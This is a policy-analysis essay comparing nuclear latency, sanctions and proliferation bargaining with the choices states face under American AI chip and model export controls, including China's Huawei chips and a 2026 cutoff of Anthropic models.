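A state's position would be closest to Japan's nuclear one if AI progress were slow and the premium large, because the goal would be valuable and would stay the same long enough for the state to prepare. Progress is currently fast, and the premium is modest for much office work but larger for hacking and long professional tasks. The premium would grow quickly if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models or American companies kept theirs private.

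AI latency is a sensible hedge in the first two cases and a partial one in the others. It costs a few billion dollars, about 1% of the cost of Leicht's project, so a government can pay for it without being sure which future is coming. Winter-Levy likewise recommends keeping options open where the right choice is unclear, but warns that countries that wait for certainty may be too late. One of Winter-Levy's examples is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could know how much they would matter to AI.

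### What governments are funding

The European Union has offered the clearest new funding since June. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres. Brookings reports that the EU and national governments will contribute up to €10 billion, about half of it from the EU, and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The total of about €30 billion ($35 billion) is 7% of what Leicht thinks a frontier project would cost. The public share alone would pay for the 64,000-chip reserve several times over, but the chips would help in a cutoff only if governments had the right to take them over from other customers.

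South Korea supports several groups of companies that compete to build national models. The programme began before the June cutoff. Four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models.

Japan's technology development agency has selected Noetra, a venture with 44 investors, to build models for robots, factories and other physical systems. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Brookings notes that relying on these chips exposes the project to American jurisdiction, and suggests that middle powers jointly buy and store advanced chips and keep open models as a fallback. Japan already owns the plutonium for its nuclear hedge, but it would have to buy each new generation of chips from Nvidia to keep an AI hedge up to date.

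## Is open defiance cheaper in AI?

Japan has lost no allies over its nuclear hedge because it has always stopped short of building a bomb. India, Pakistan and North Korea built theirs and faced years of sanctions as a result. A state that defies the suppliers of AI technology breaks no treaty and so far risks much lighter punishment. But it has to keep up the effort indefinitely, and success would protect it less than a few nuclear warheads would.

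### What defiance cost India, Pakistan and North Korea

The main penalty for India's 1974 test was the loss of nuclear trade. Canada ended its cooperation, and for the next three decades India could import few reactors and little uranium. India had planned to have 10 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3, though a shortage of money also contributed to the shortfall.

India suffered less from its next tests. In May 1998 it exploded five devices, and the United States stopped most aid, arms sales and government-backed loans. India raised $4.2 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad, and its economy still grew by about 6% that year. The United States began easing the sanctions within months and lifted most of the rest in September 2001. When the suppliers exempted India from their rules in 2008, they did not require it to give up any warheads.

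Defiance hurt Pakistan more, because it was poorer and relied on American help. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who later became prime minister, spoke of Pakistanis having to "eat grass or leaves" to get the bomb, according to Asterisk. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but resumed it on a large scale two years later, when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It cut off aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left, and withheld F-16 fighters for which Pakistan had already paid hundreds of millions of dollars. Pakistan responded to India's 1998 nuclear tests with its own within weeks. Its foreign reserves were so low that the government froze its citizens' foreign-currency accounts. Pakistan has never received an exemption like India's.

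North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested its first bomb in 2006. In 2016 and 2017 the United Nations banned most of its main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood. By 2018 its exports had fallen by about 90%.

No enemy has tried to conquer any of the three since they built the bomb, but smaller attacks have continued. India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, and India struck Pakistani territory with missiles and aircraft in May 2025.

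### Who dares to defy

Sanctions are more effective than they appear from these three states alone, as the political scientist Nicholas Miller explained in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s new American laws made sanctions against states seeking the bomb close to automatic, so leaders could foresee the penalty before starting a weapons program. Miller found that the threat deterred states that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection. Those that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, and sanctions then failed to stop them. Robichaud's *Asterisk* essay likewise argues that sanctions have a mixed record in hard cases but that the prospect of them has deterred other states.

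Programmes that never started are hard to count, and many governments had other reasons not to want the bomb. But Taiwan and South Korea, which relied on American protection, gave up weapons projects in the 1970s under American pressure, as one would expect from Miller's argument.

The same selection effect applies to AI. The state that most openly defies the chip controls is China, which has the world's second-largest economy, its own chip industry and a nuclear arsenal. We can infer little from China's success or failure about what Vietnam or Brazil could do, since both have far fewer resources of their own and would lose far more in a dispute with the United States.

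### Replacing the suppliers

No treaty forbids a state from building a frontier model, so an excluded state defies the controls by making for itself what others will not sell it. The United States has tried to make even this illegal under its own law. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The warning worried companies outside China but did not stop Chinese companies from using the chips.

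China has also refused chips it could have had. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong. Those chips could have carried out more than 18 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Beijing turned them away partly to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, even though it was short of computing power.

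Those chipmakers have taken over much of the home market. Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the company's share at about 95% before the controls, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The market research firm IDC put it at 34% in the first half of 2026, against 28% for Huawei, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

Market share can rise without customers getting more computing power. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped to China in those six months, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year earlier, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei's shipments rose from over 300,000 to 572,000, enough to replace about half of the lost Nvidia chips, but Huawei's chips are slower. Other Chinese companies, such as Alibaba's chip division and Cambricon, made up some of the rest.

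### How large the gap remains

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It measures both companies' output in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated speed.

| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

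Even Huawei's output is enough for about 27 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, so China could train a large model without buying American chips. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so one such run would take 64,000 Ascend 950s, if they spent no more time idle than H100s. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes for the better version, they would cost about $1.3 billion, compared with $800 million to $960 million for 32,000 H200s, a difference that a country the size of China can afford.

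Huawei will find it harder to make enough chips. Its main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects about a third of its 2026 chips to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory. Half of the chips use a slower kind of memory instead. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Export controls also keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, therefore fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Huawei can partly compensate by putting more silicon into each chip and linking more chips together, but Nvidia is doing both too. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Such forecasts depend on how many working chips Chinese factories will produce, which outsiders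 have to guess.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Epoch AI's Cottier and Bye (November 2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many chips would fill them. They arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, the model before the 950, and 8,000 older ones. Together these would have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

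The site is also less of a Chinese achievement than it seems. Engineers who took apart a 910C found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Much of what looks like open defiance at Horinger therefore depends on stockpiling and covert procurement.

China's nuclear programme began in a similar way. Soviet engineers helped to build its first uranium enrichment plant, but Moscow refused to provide a sample bomb in June 1959 and withdrew its experts the next year. China named its first bomb "596" after the month of that refusal and tested it in October 1964. That test achieved what China had set out to do, whereas Huawei is trying to catch up with a company that releases a better chip almost every year.

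### Running models and training them

Chinese chips are closer to replacing American ones for running finished models than for training new ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek already serves a substantial number of requests to one of its models, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend 950s. In two hours of operating data published by DeepSeek, the system typically began to answer in about 0.3 seconds and then produced roughly 138 tokens a second for each request. Most of the text in those requests was already stored from earlier ones, which greatly reduced the computation needed, so the figures don't show how the chips would perform on entirely new text.

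The economics of running a model differ from those of training one because memory speed can matter more than arithmetic when a model writes an answer. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on the better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 buys as much memory speed as a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300, but less than a third as much arithmetic. Training depends more on arithmetic, and it also requires thousands of chips to work together for months, which is harder with Huawei's less mature software.

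There is less public evidence on training. An early attempt to use Huawei chips delayed one of DeepSeek's models, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The delivery company Meituan says it has since trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of that claim as still to be examined. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, July 2026) found that Chinese chips had taken more than half of the Chinese market, while Nvidia still dominated the most demanding work.

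### Whether the controls sped up substitution

Many people in both countries argue that the controls have backfired. Zhang (2026), in *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who say that further restrictions could prompt more innovation in China. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has complained that the controls gave the Chinese market to Huawei. Both sources have an interest in saying so, but good evidence supports part of the claim. Chinese companies that would have chosen Nvidia now buy from Huawei. Their orders help pay for its next chips, and its engineers learn from these customers what to fix.

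Beijing wanted its own chips anyway. Huawei launched its first large Ascend chip in 2019, three years before the chip controls, though Washington had already blacklisted the company. Nobody can say how far Huawei would have got if Chinese companies had remained free to buy Nvidia's best products.

Separating the different controls clarifies the dispute. Refusing to sell China finished AI chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while refusing to sell it lithography machines and memory limits how many Chinese companies can make. The United States has done both, so Chinese chipmakers cannot meet the demand for their chips. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC's factories are running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

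CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, concludes that the controls should stay. It calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. That fits Epoch AI's figures, since three million H200s would be more than three times Huawei's output for the year. The calculation also shows that, for the next few years, making its own chips gives China much less computing power than unrestricted imports would.

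Until November 2026, Chinese companies covered part of the shortfall by renting chips abroad, which supplied roughly 30% of their AI compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected the capacity they could rent to grow from about one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That lost growth would be about twice what Huawei will make in 2026. Since the new rule on foreign data centres, Tencent has warned that its next models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba has said it may build fewer data centres than planned.

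An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are most exposed because they have to rent from larger rivals. Moonshot publishes the best open model, so pressure on China could also leave other excluded states with weaker models to download.

Those states cannot yet get large numbers of chips from Huawei. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had postponed selling its AI chips worldwide.

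### What success buys

North Korea last tested a nuclear weapon in 2017, and its enemies are no less afraid of its bombs today. By contrast, a state that replaces its AI suppliers has to keep developing its own substitutes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in speed per chip to grow from about sevenfold to about 17.5-fold in 2027, even if Huawei keeps to its published plans.

A chip industry's factories, trained engineers and software nevertheless remain useful after any single chip is out of date, and no foreign government can switch them off.

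AI also makes a poor deterrent. Deterrence works when an enemy knows what will happen if it attacks, and a nuclear test can show this without making the bomb less effective. A state that threatened to shut down an enemy's power grid with AI-written cyberattacks would have to prove that it could, and the enemy could then fix the flaws exposed by the demonstration. An excellent language model would not have made Iran any safer from bombing in June 2025. An AI system that could reliably disable an enemy's forces would be a better deterrent, but no state has shown that it has one.

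China can accept this because it already has nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. It wants AI for economic growth, military strength and influence, and it gets some of each even from systems that are a year behind. AI probably wouldn't protect a weaker state the way the bomb protects North Korea.

### If the great powers banned other states' projects

Defiance would be more dangerous if the United States and China agreed to ban everyone else from building frontier models. An ordinary research project would then be a violation, and the two governments might punish it with sanctions, sabotage or air strikes.

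A decade ago, the United States and a few allies could have kept advanced AI chips from almost any state. Now that Huawei makes its own, a ban would also need China's consent, so China's defiance has already given it a say in any rules restricting chips.

Inspectors would then have to know what other states' chips were doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn only that the chip was in use, which protects business secrets. The method works only on chips that inspectors know about and cannot distinguish training a model from running one for customers, so inspectors would still have to visit.

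The great powers would have to restrain their own companies too. A ban on building frontier models would achieve little if other states could download them, so American and Chinese companies would have to stop publishing their best weights. They would also have to keep their methods secret, which is difficult. In a study that Hatz summarises, Toby Ord used Soviet spying on the wartime American bomb project to argue that rivals would stay close behind even if AI companies matched that project's security. As algorithms improved, inspectors would have to police ever smaller projects.

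Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on any of this soon. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, compare the failed Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve American dominance, with the NPT of 1968. By the mid-1960s each superpower could destroy the other, so neither could gain dominance, and both stood to lose if more states acquired the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers can reach an agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability in AI would mean and see a benefit in joint restraint.

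Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but the reasoning applies well to the present. The United States still hopes to extend its lead in AI and China hopes to erase it, so a freeze would disappoint at least one of them. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that each can already sabotage the other's projects, the two are closer to mutual vulnerability than their policies suggest. The NPT also did not need every nuclear power to agree at the start, since France and China stayed out until 1992.

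Other states would object to unequal treatment. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, published "Against Nuclear Apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*. He objected that the NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons indefinitely and denies them to everyone else, although every state has security concerns. Hatz notes that critics make a similar complaint about proposals for a "club" of advanced states that would control AI chips.

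The charge would be stronger against an AI ban. A state without nuclear weapons can still have power stations, hospitals and a modern economy, but all of these may come to need advanced AI, and a state forbidden to develop it would depend on two foreign governments for it. Most members of the NPT also chose to join, partly because they feared their neighbours' bombs, whereas a ban imposed by the great powers would lack such consent. The great powers could best answer the charge by limiting their own projects too, particularly if they justified the ban by the danger that anyone might lose control of a very advanced system.

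A ban that governments thought unfair would be harder to enforce, because they would be slower to report smugglers or join sanctions. But Miller's finding suggests that few states would openly defy a joint American and Chinese ban, since hardly any could manage if they lost trade with both countries. Even North Korea does more than 90% of its trade with China. The ban's strength would depend on how firmly the United States and China agreed, and each would be tempted to exempt useful partners, as the United States did with Pakistan in 1981 and India in 2008.

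## What can an excluded state bargain with?

Governments make exceptions for states that have something they want. The United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army and wanted India as a partner in Asia, so it bent the nuclear rules for both. Other states have won concessions by threatening to build a bomb and then offering not to. The equivalent threat is much weaker in AI, so excluded states have to bargain more with the materials, factories, electricity and customers that others need.

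### A threat and a promise

In 1975 American intelligence analysts noticed that several allies were using the possibility of building nuclear weapons to put pressure on Washington. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had asked for more military aid or firmer defence commitments, and Japan had bargained for the return of Okinawa, as Tristan Volpe recounts in *Threatening Proliferation* (2018). The analysts expected more such cases, and over the next four decades Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia all tried the same tactic.

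An excluded state can bargain with its nuclear programme only if the other side believes both that it will build a bomb if refused and that it will stop if given concessions. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that each step towards a bomb makes the threat more convincing but the promise harder to believe. He finds a "sweet spot" for bargaining around the point where a state becomes able to produce fissile material.

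A simple calculation shows why the middle is best. The most that the other side should pay is

(chance of a bomb if it refuses − chance of a bomb if it pays) × loss from a bomb

The percentages in the table are invented.

| State's position | Chance if refused | Chance if paid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot yet make fissile material | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Has just opened an enrichment or reprocessing plant | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
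| Has run a large programme for decades | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

The state with the new plant can ask for the most. The older programme is more dangerous, but paying its owner changes less.

### Three nuclear bargains

South Korea tried to bargain too early. The United States withdrew about 20,000 of its 62,000 troops from the country in 1971. President Park Chung-hee then began a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Volpe interprets this as an attempt to prevent further withdrawals. In response, the United States threatened to withhold loans for a power reactor and to reconsider the alliance. Park joined the NPT in 1975 and gave up the French plant the next year. South Korea kept its loans and American protection, but in 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would withdraw the remaining ground troops. He shelved the plan two years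 later, mainly because of opposition at home and new estimates of North Korea's strength.

North Korea had more to bargain with in 1994 because it already had a reactor and a reprocessing plant. That spring it unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs. Under the Agreed Framework, signed in October, it froze both plants and let inspectors watch them. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two power reactors and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. The consortium stopped supplying oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. North Korea had received oil for most of eight years but never got a working power reactor. The United States had gained eight years without further plutonium separation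 at the frozen site.

In 2015 Iran agreed to give up about 98% of its enriched uranium, remove roughly two thirds of its centrifuges and accept close inspection. This lengthened the time it would need to enrich uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, other governments lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions, and Iran's oil exports roughly doubled. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and in September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back the United Nations sanctions.

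Volpe's theory is mainly about whether the state making the threat will keep its promise of restraint. The Iranian case shows that the state offering concessions in return may break its own promise, which matters just as much to a government that gives up technology for access. The political scientist Fuhrmann (2026), who has argued that states can benefit from nuclear latency without building weapons, calls the path to such leverage "rocky and uncertain".

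### Why a threat to build carries less weight in AI

Few states are at the sweet spot in AI. Most could not build a frontier model even if Washington refused them everything, so their threat to build one is close to empty. A coalition might manage it, but Leicht's $500 billion project would need about 3 million American chips. The coalition's members, like South Korea in the 1970s, would be threatening the country whose supplies and protection they need.

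A state that can build advanced AI has difficulty making a credible promise not to. Inspectors could put seals and cameras on North Korea's reactor and see whether it was running. But a data centre may run at full power whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model, so inspectors who see it running may not know which it is doing. If paying a capable state not to build lowers the chance that it builds only from 99% to 90%, its promise is worth very little to the states that pay.

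Leading states also usually lose less when an excluded state builds its own AI model than when it builds nuclear weapons. A few bombs can offset a stronger enemy's whole army, but one more model a year behind the frontier barely changes the balance of power.

China is the main exception, because it can already train large models and could offer some forms of restraint that would be easy to check. If Beijing promised that Chinese companies would stop publishing the weights of models with strong hacking abilities, anyone could see whether they had stopped. The companies could still build such models and use them privately, so Washington would get only a limit on the models' spread. To check a broader promise to limit training, inspectors would have to visit and count China's chips.

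A rich coalition could also make a credible threat if it bought the chips before bargaining. Ward-Jackson advises the opposite order, pooling bargaining power first and building later. That is cheaper, but it leaves Washington free to deny the coalition the chips.

Other states can threaten to buy from China. The Emirati AI company G42 used Huawei equipment and had investments in Chinese companies, which worried American officials. G42 agreed to remove the equipment and sell the investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. This fits Volpe's theory better than a threat to build a model would, because G42 was already doing business with China and outsiders could check that the equipment was gone. The threat is weaker while Huawei has too few AI chips to export, though states can still download Chinese models.

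### Suppliers that are hard to replace

Winter-Levy considers leverage over a supply-chain chokepoint useful in almost every future, and most useful in those where AI most threatens a middle power's position. But governments often overlook the leverage they have. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy documents and found that four of the AI supply chain's 137 elements account for about a third of all references: public investment, standards, rules for hosting data, and national datasets. A third of the elements are never mentioned.

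The chipmaker Nexperia illustrates Liu and Turobov's warning that hosting a company's headquarters or factory does not give a government control. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands, has a Chinese owner, and sends many of its chips to China for packaging. In September 2025 the Dutch government took power over the company's decisions. Within days, China blocked exports from the packaging plant, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

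The Netherlands seems to have much more leverage through ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. But the machines' light source comes from California, so Washington could retaliate against ASML. A Dutch export ban would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea before the United States, because their chipmakers are among ASML's main customers for these machines. Machines already installed would keep running, at least until they needed parts or servicing. American AI companies might not feel a shortage for many months, whereas Washington cut off two models in an evening.

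The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule offers some evidence that a position in the chip supply chain can still win a state better treatment. It would have given almost unrestricted access to chips to 18 favoured allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but not Poland or Portugal. However, the 18 also included New Zealand, which has little to offer in chipmaking, and left out Singapore and Israel, which have substantial chip industries. Political closeness probably mattered at least as much as supply chains.

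South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia could not easily do without it. A refusal to sell would therefore hurt faster than a ban on lithography machines. But Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory plants in China with American equipment. In August 2025 Washington announced the end of their standing permission to send such equipment there, and later approved shipments for one year at a time. Seoul would put those plants at risk if it blocked memory sales.

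Japan has tried using materials as leverage. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over compensation for wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on three chemicals that Korean companies needed to make chips and screens. The companies used their stocks, found other suppliers and kept their factories open. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president offered to compensate the victims from a Korean fund. The controls may have contributed to that offer, but they also led Korean companies to depend less on Japan.

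### China's rare earths

China has used supply-chain leverage against American technology controls more successfully than any other state. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in cars, missiles and industrial machines. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Shortages appeared within weeks, and Ford had to stop a factory in Chicago for several days.

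Washington responded in May by blocking sales of chip-design software to China. It let the sales resume in early July, after the two governments reached a deal on rare earths. That month it also allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 chip in China again, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to the agreement on rare-earth magnets. Officials also argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia, so rare earths may not have been the only reason. But few other concessions on AI chips are so clearly linked to an excluded state's leverage.

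In October China announced much wider controls. Foreign companies would have needed its permission to export some products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, even if they made them outside China. Chinese officials would have reviewed exports for use in advanced chips and military AI case by case. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that China would suspend these controls for a year. For the same period, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones.

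China obtained more from a few months of rare-earth shortages than from years of complaining about the chip controls. It did not obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States considered more important than the H20. Repeated cutoffs also lead customers to find other suppliers. Japan bought about 90% of its rare earths from China before a brief cutoff in 2010. It then invested in an Australian supplier, and its dependence on China later fell to about 60%. The American government likewise bought a stake in the rare-earth miner MP Materials in July 2025.

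Most excluded states have nothing comparable. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, lists Chile, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as well as China and Australia, among the sources of chip materials. But a mine gives a government much less leverage if another country refines the ore.

### Land, electricity and customers

The Gulf states offered money, land and plentiful energy. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about 120 times as much as the 42-megawatt project described earlier. Under a preliminary agreement, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The Emirates had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States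 over ten years.

The Commerce Department was slow to grant approvals. In November 2025 it authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Either allotment would be enough for more than one training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, since a GB300 is faster than an H200. The Gulf states thus obtained access that most countries not allied with the United States did not have, but Washington still decides on each licence.

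A government that hosts a data centre might hope to guarantee its access to the models inside by threatening to cut off the electricity or seize the chips if Washington withdrew a model. Turkey successfully used similar leverage against an American arms embargo. Congress imposed the embargo in February 1975, after Turkey invaded Cyprus with American weapons, and that July Turkey suspended operations at most American bases on its territory. These included hard-to-replace stations that monitored Soviet missile tests. Congress relaxed the embargo within months but did not fully lift it until 1978.

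An AI company can move its work more easily than the United States could move a listening station near the Soviet border. It can send users' requests to another data centre and delete its weights remotely, leaving the host with chips that nobody will service. The host has more leverage if its site provides a large share of the company's computing power and spare capacity is scarce elsewhere. Even then, hosting would not have exempted anyone from the order of June 2026, which depended on nationality. Iran's attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres have also made the region riskier to build in.

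A large market gives a state leverage mainly through foreign companies, which lobby their own governments to keep access to it. Nvidia has lobbied Washington for years to let it sell to China, and an American AI company with millions of European customers has a similar reason to argue against cutting them off. But a government that threatens American technology companies can lose more than it gains. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States, so the threat of higher tariffs gave Washington more leverage than Canada had from its market's value to a few technology companies.

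### What allies obtained in June 2026

Before the order of 12 June, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in "more than 15 countries", including health, power, water and communications providers, to look for flaws in their own systems. That number comes from a company statement in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report. Winter-Levy puts the number at fifteen partner countries and notes that the cutoff came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced the expansion. Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order withdrew the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

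Britain reportedly asked for an exemption. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) cites the Telegraph, which quoted a source as saying there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the order for everyone than for particular allies. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) relies on the same newspaper, so it does not independently confirm the story. But a Trump administration official separately told an American newspaper that it would make no sense to exempt one country.

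The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France that same week. Several delegations discussed access for "trusted partners" (countries or companies), mainly with Lutnick around the opening dinner. French President Emmanuel Macron led further talks with leaders and company executives and planned to press for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz told reporters that the technology's potential "should be available for all countries" (The National, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" and that countries needed to "build out and diversify" (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026).

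These were requests, and no leader is known to have threatened to withhold anything. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that the EU avoided making a fuss and pushed for closer cooperation. Arthur Mensch, who heads Mistral, told Politico that the lunch with AI executives had not addressed the suspension "head-on". He had instead spoken there about how countries depend on each other's supply chains, the closest thing to a use of leverage in the public accounts. The leaders agreed to work on common standards for frontier models but, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*, settled nothing on access.

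### Pax Silica

Many of these governments had already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative that might have been expected to protect them. It is a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed it with the United States in December 2025, and Qatar and the Emirates followed, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington think tank. Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* quotes the State Department as saying that one aim is to ensure "aligned nations can develop and deploy transformative technologies at scale". Six months later, Washington blocked the Japanese and British signatories from using Fable and Mythos.

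The declaration still kept attracting members. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, while the models were still unavailable to Europeans (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). By the end of its June summit, the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) reports that critics find it unfocused, centred on the United States and non-binding.

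Joining Pax Silica may even weaken a supplier's position towards Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers see the group as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Members that coordinate their controls under American leadership can put more pressure on China, but they have less freedom to use the same chokepoints in a dispute with the United States.

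Seth (2026) reported in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, published on 26 June, that Indian officials said Washington had pledged India continued access to AI. Britain had failed to get an exemption ten days earlier. But Washington gives up much less by offering a general assurance than by granting an exemption from an order already in force, and the assurance would be hard to enforce.

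### Whether leverage helped to end the cutoff

Allied leverage probably played little part in the reversal on 30 June. The official explanation is that the Commerce Department had reviewed its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had made security commitments in return, and the government was under pressure at home because American customers had also lost the models.

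The order in which users got the models back supports this view. The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies have Mythos first. Fable then returned to everyone at once, as the officials in the British case had predicted. On 2 July Chatham House reported that Anthropic was still working with the government on extending Mythos to foreign partners. If allied pressure had been decisive, the government would have had a reason to restore access to Britain, Japan or the EU early.

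Some evidence points the other way. The US government wanted signatures for Pax Silica in the last week of June and could hardly ask allies to trust its supply chains while denying them its best models. Any government that threatened to withhold cooperation would also have done so privately. But the dates alone cannot show that the summit influenced the decision. A cutoff that applied only to foreign users would be a better test, because the pressure would then come mainly from abroad and from companies losing foreign customers.

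### Making a promise binding

States that bought foreign reactor fuel demanded similar assurances from nuclear suppliers. The IAEA now owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fill one large power reactor. A state that complies with its safeguards agreement can buy from the reserve if a political dispute interrupts its normal supply. The reserve is more reliable than a supplier's promise because the fuel already exists and the supplier's government does not control it.

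The closest equivalent in AI would be a copy of a model's weights, held by a trusted body in an allied country together with enough chips to run it. If the US government cut off access, the custodian could run the copy. Uranium fuel keeps for decades, but a closed model about six months old may be no better than an open one that anyone can download, so the custodian would need every major new release. American officials would have to approve each transfer in advance, and the developer would have to accept one more place where its weights could be stolen.

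A guaranteed notice period would be easier to agree on. The November rule gives foreign data centres 90 days to obtain a licence, and a similar clause for hosted models would let hospitals and ministries test a replacement before they lost the original. Washington would probably insist on an exception for urgent security threats, and it justified the June order as a response to one. Allies that sell chips or memory could ask for a narrow exception and a deadline for Washington to show them evidence of the threat.
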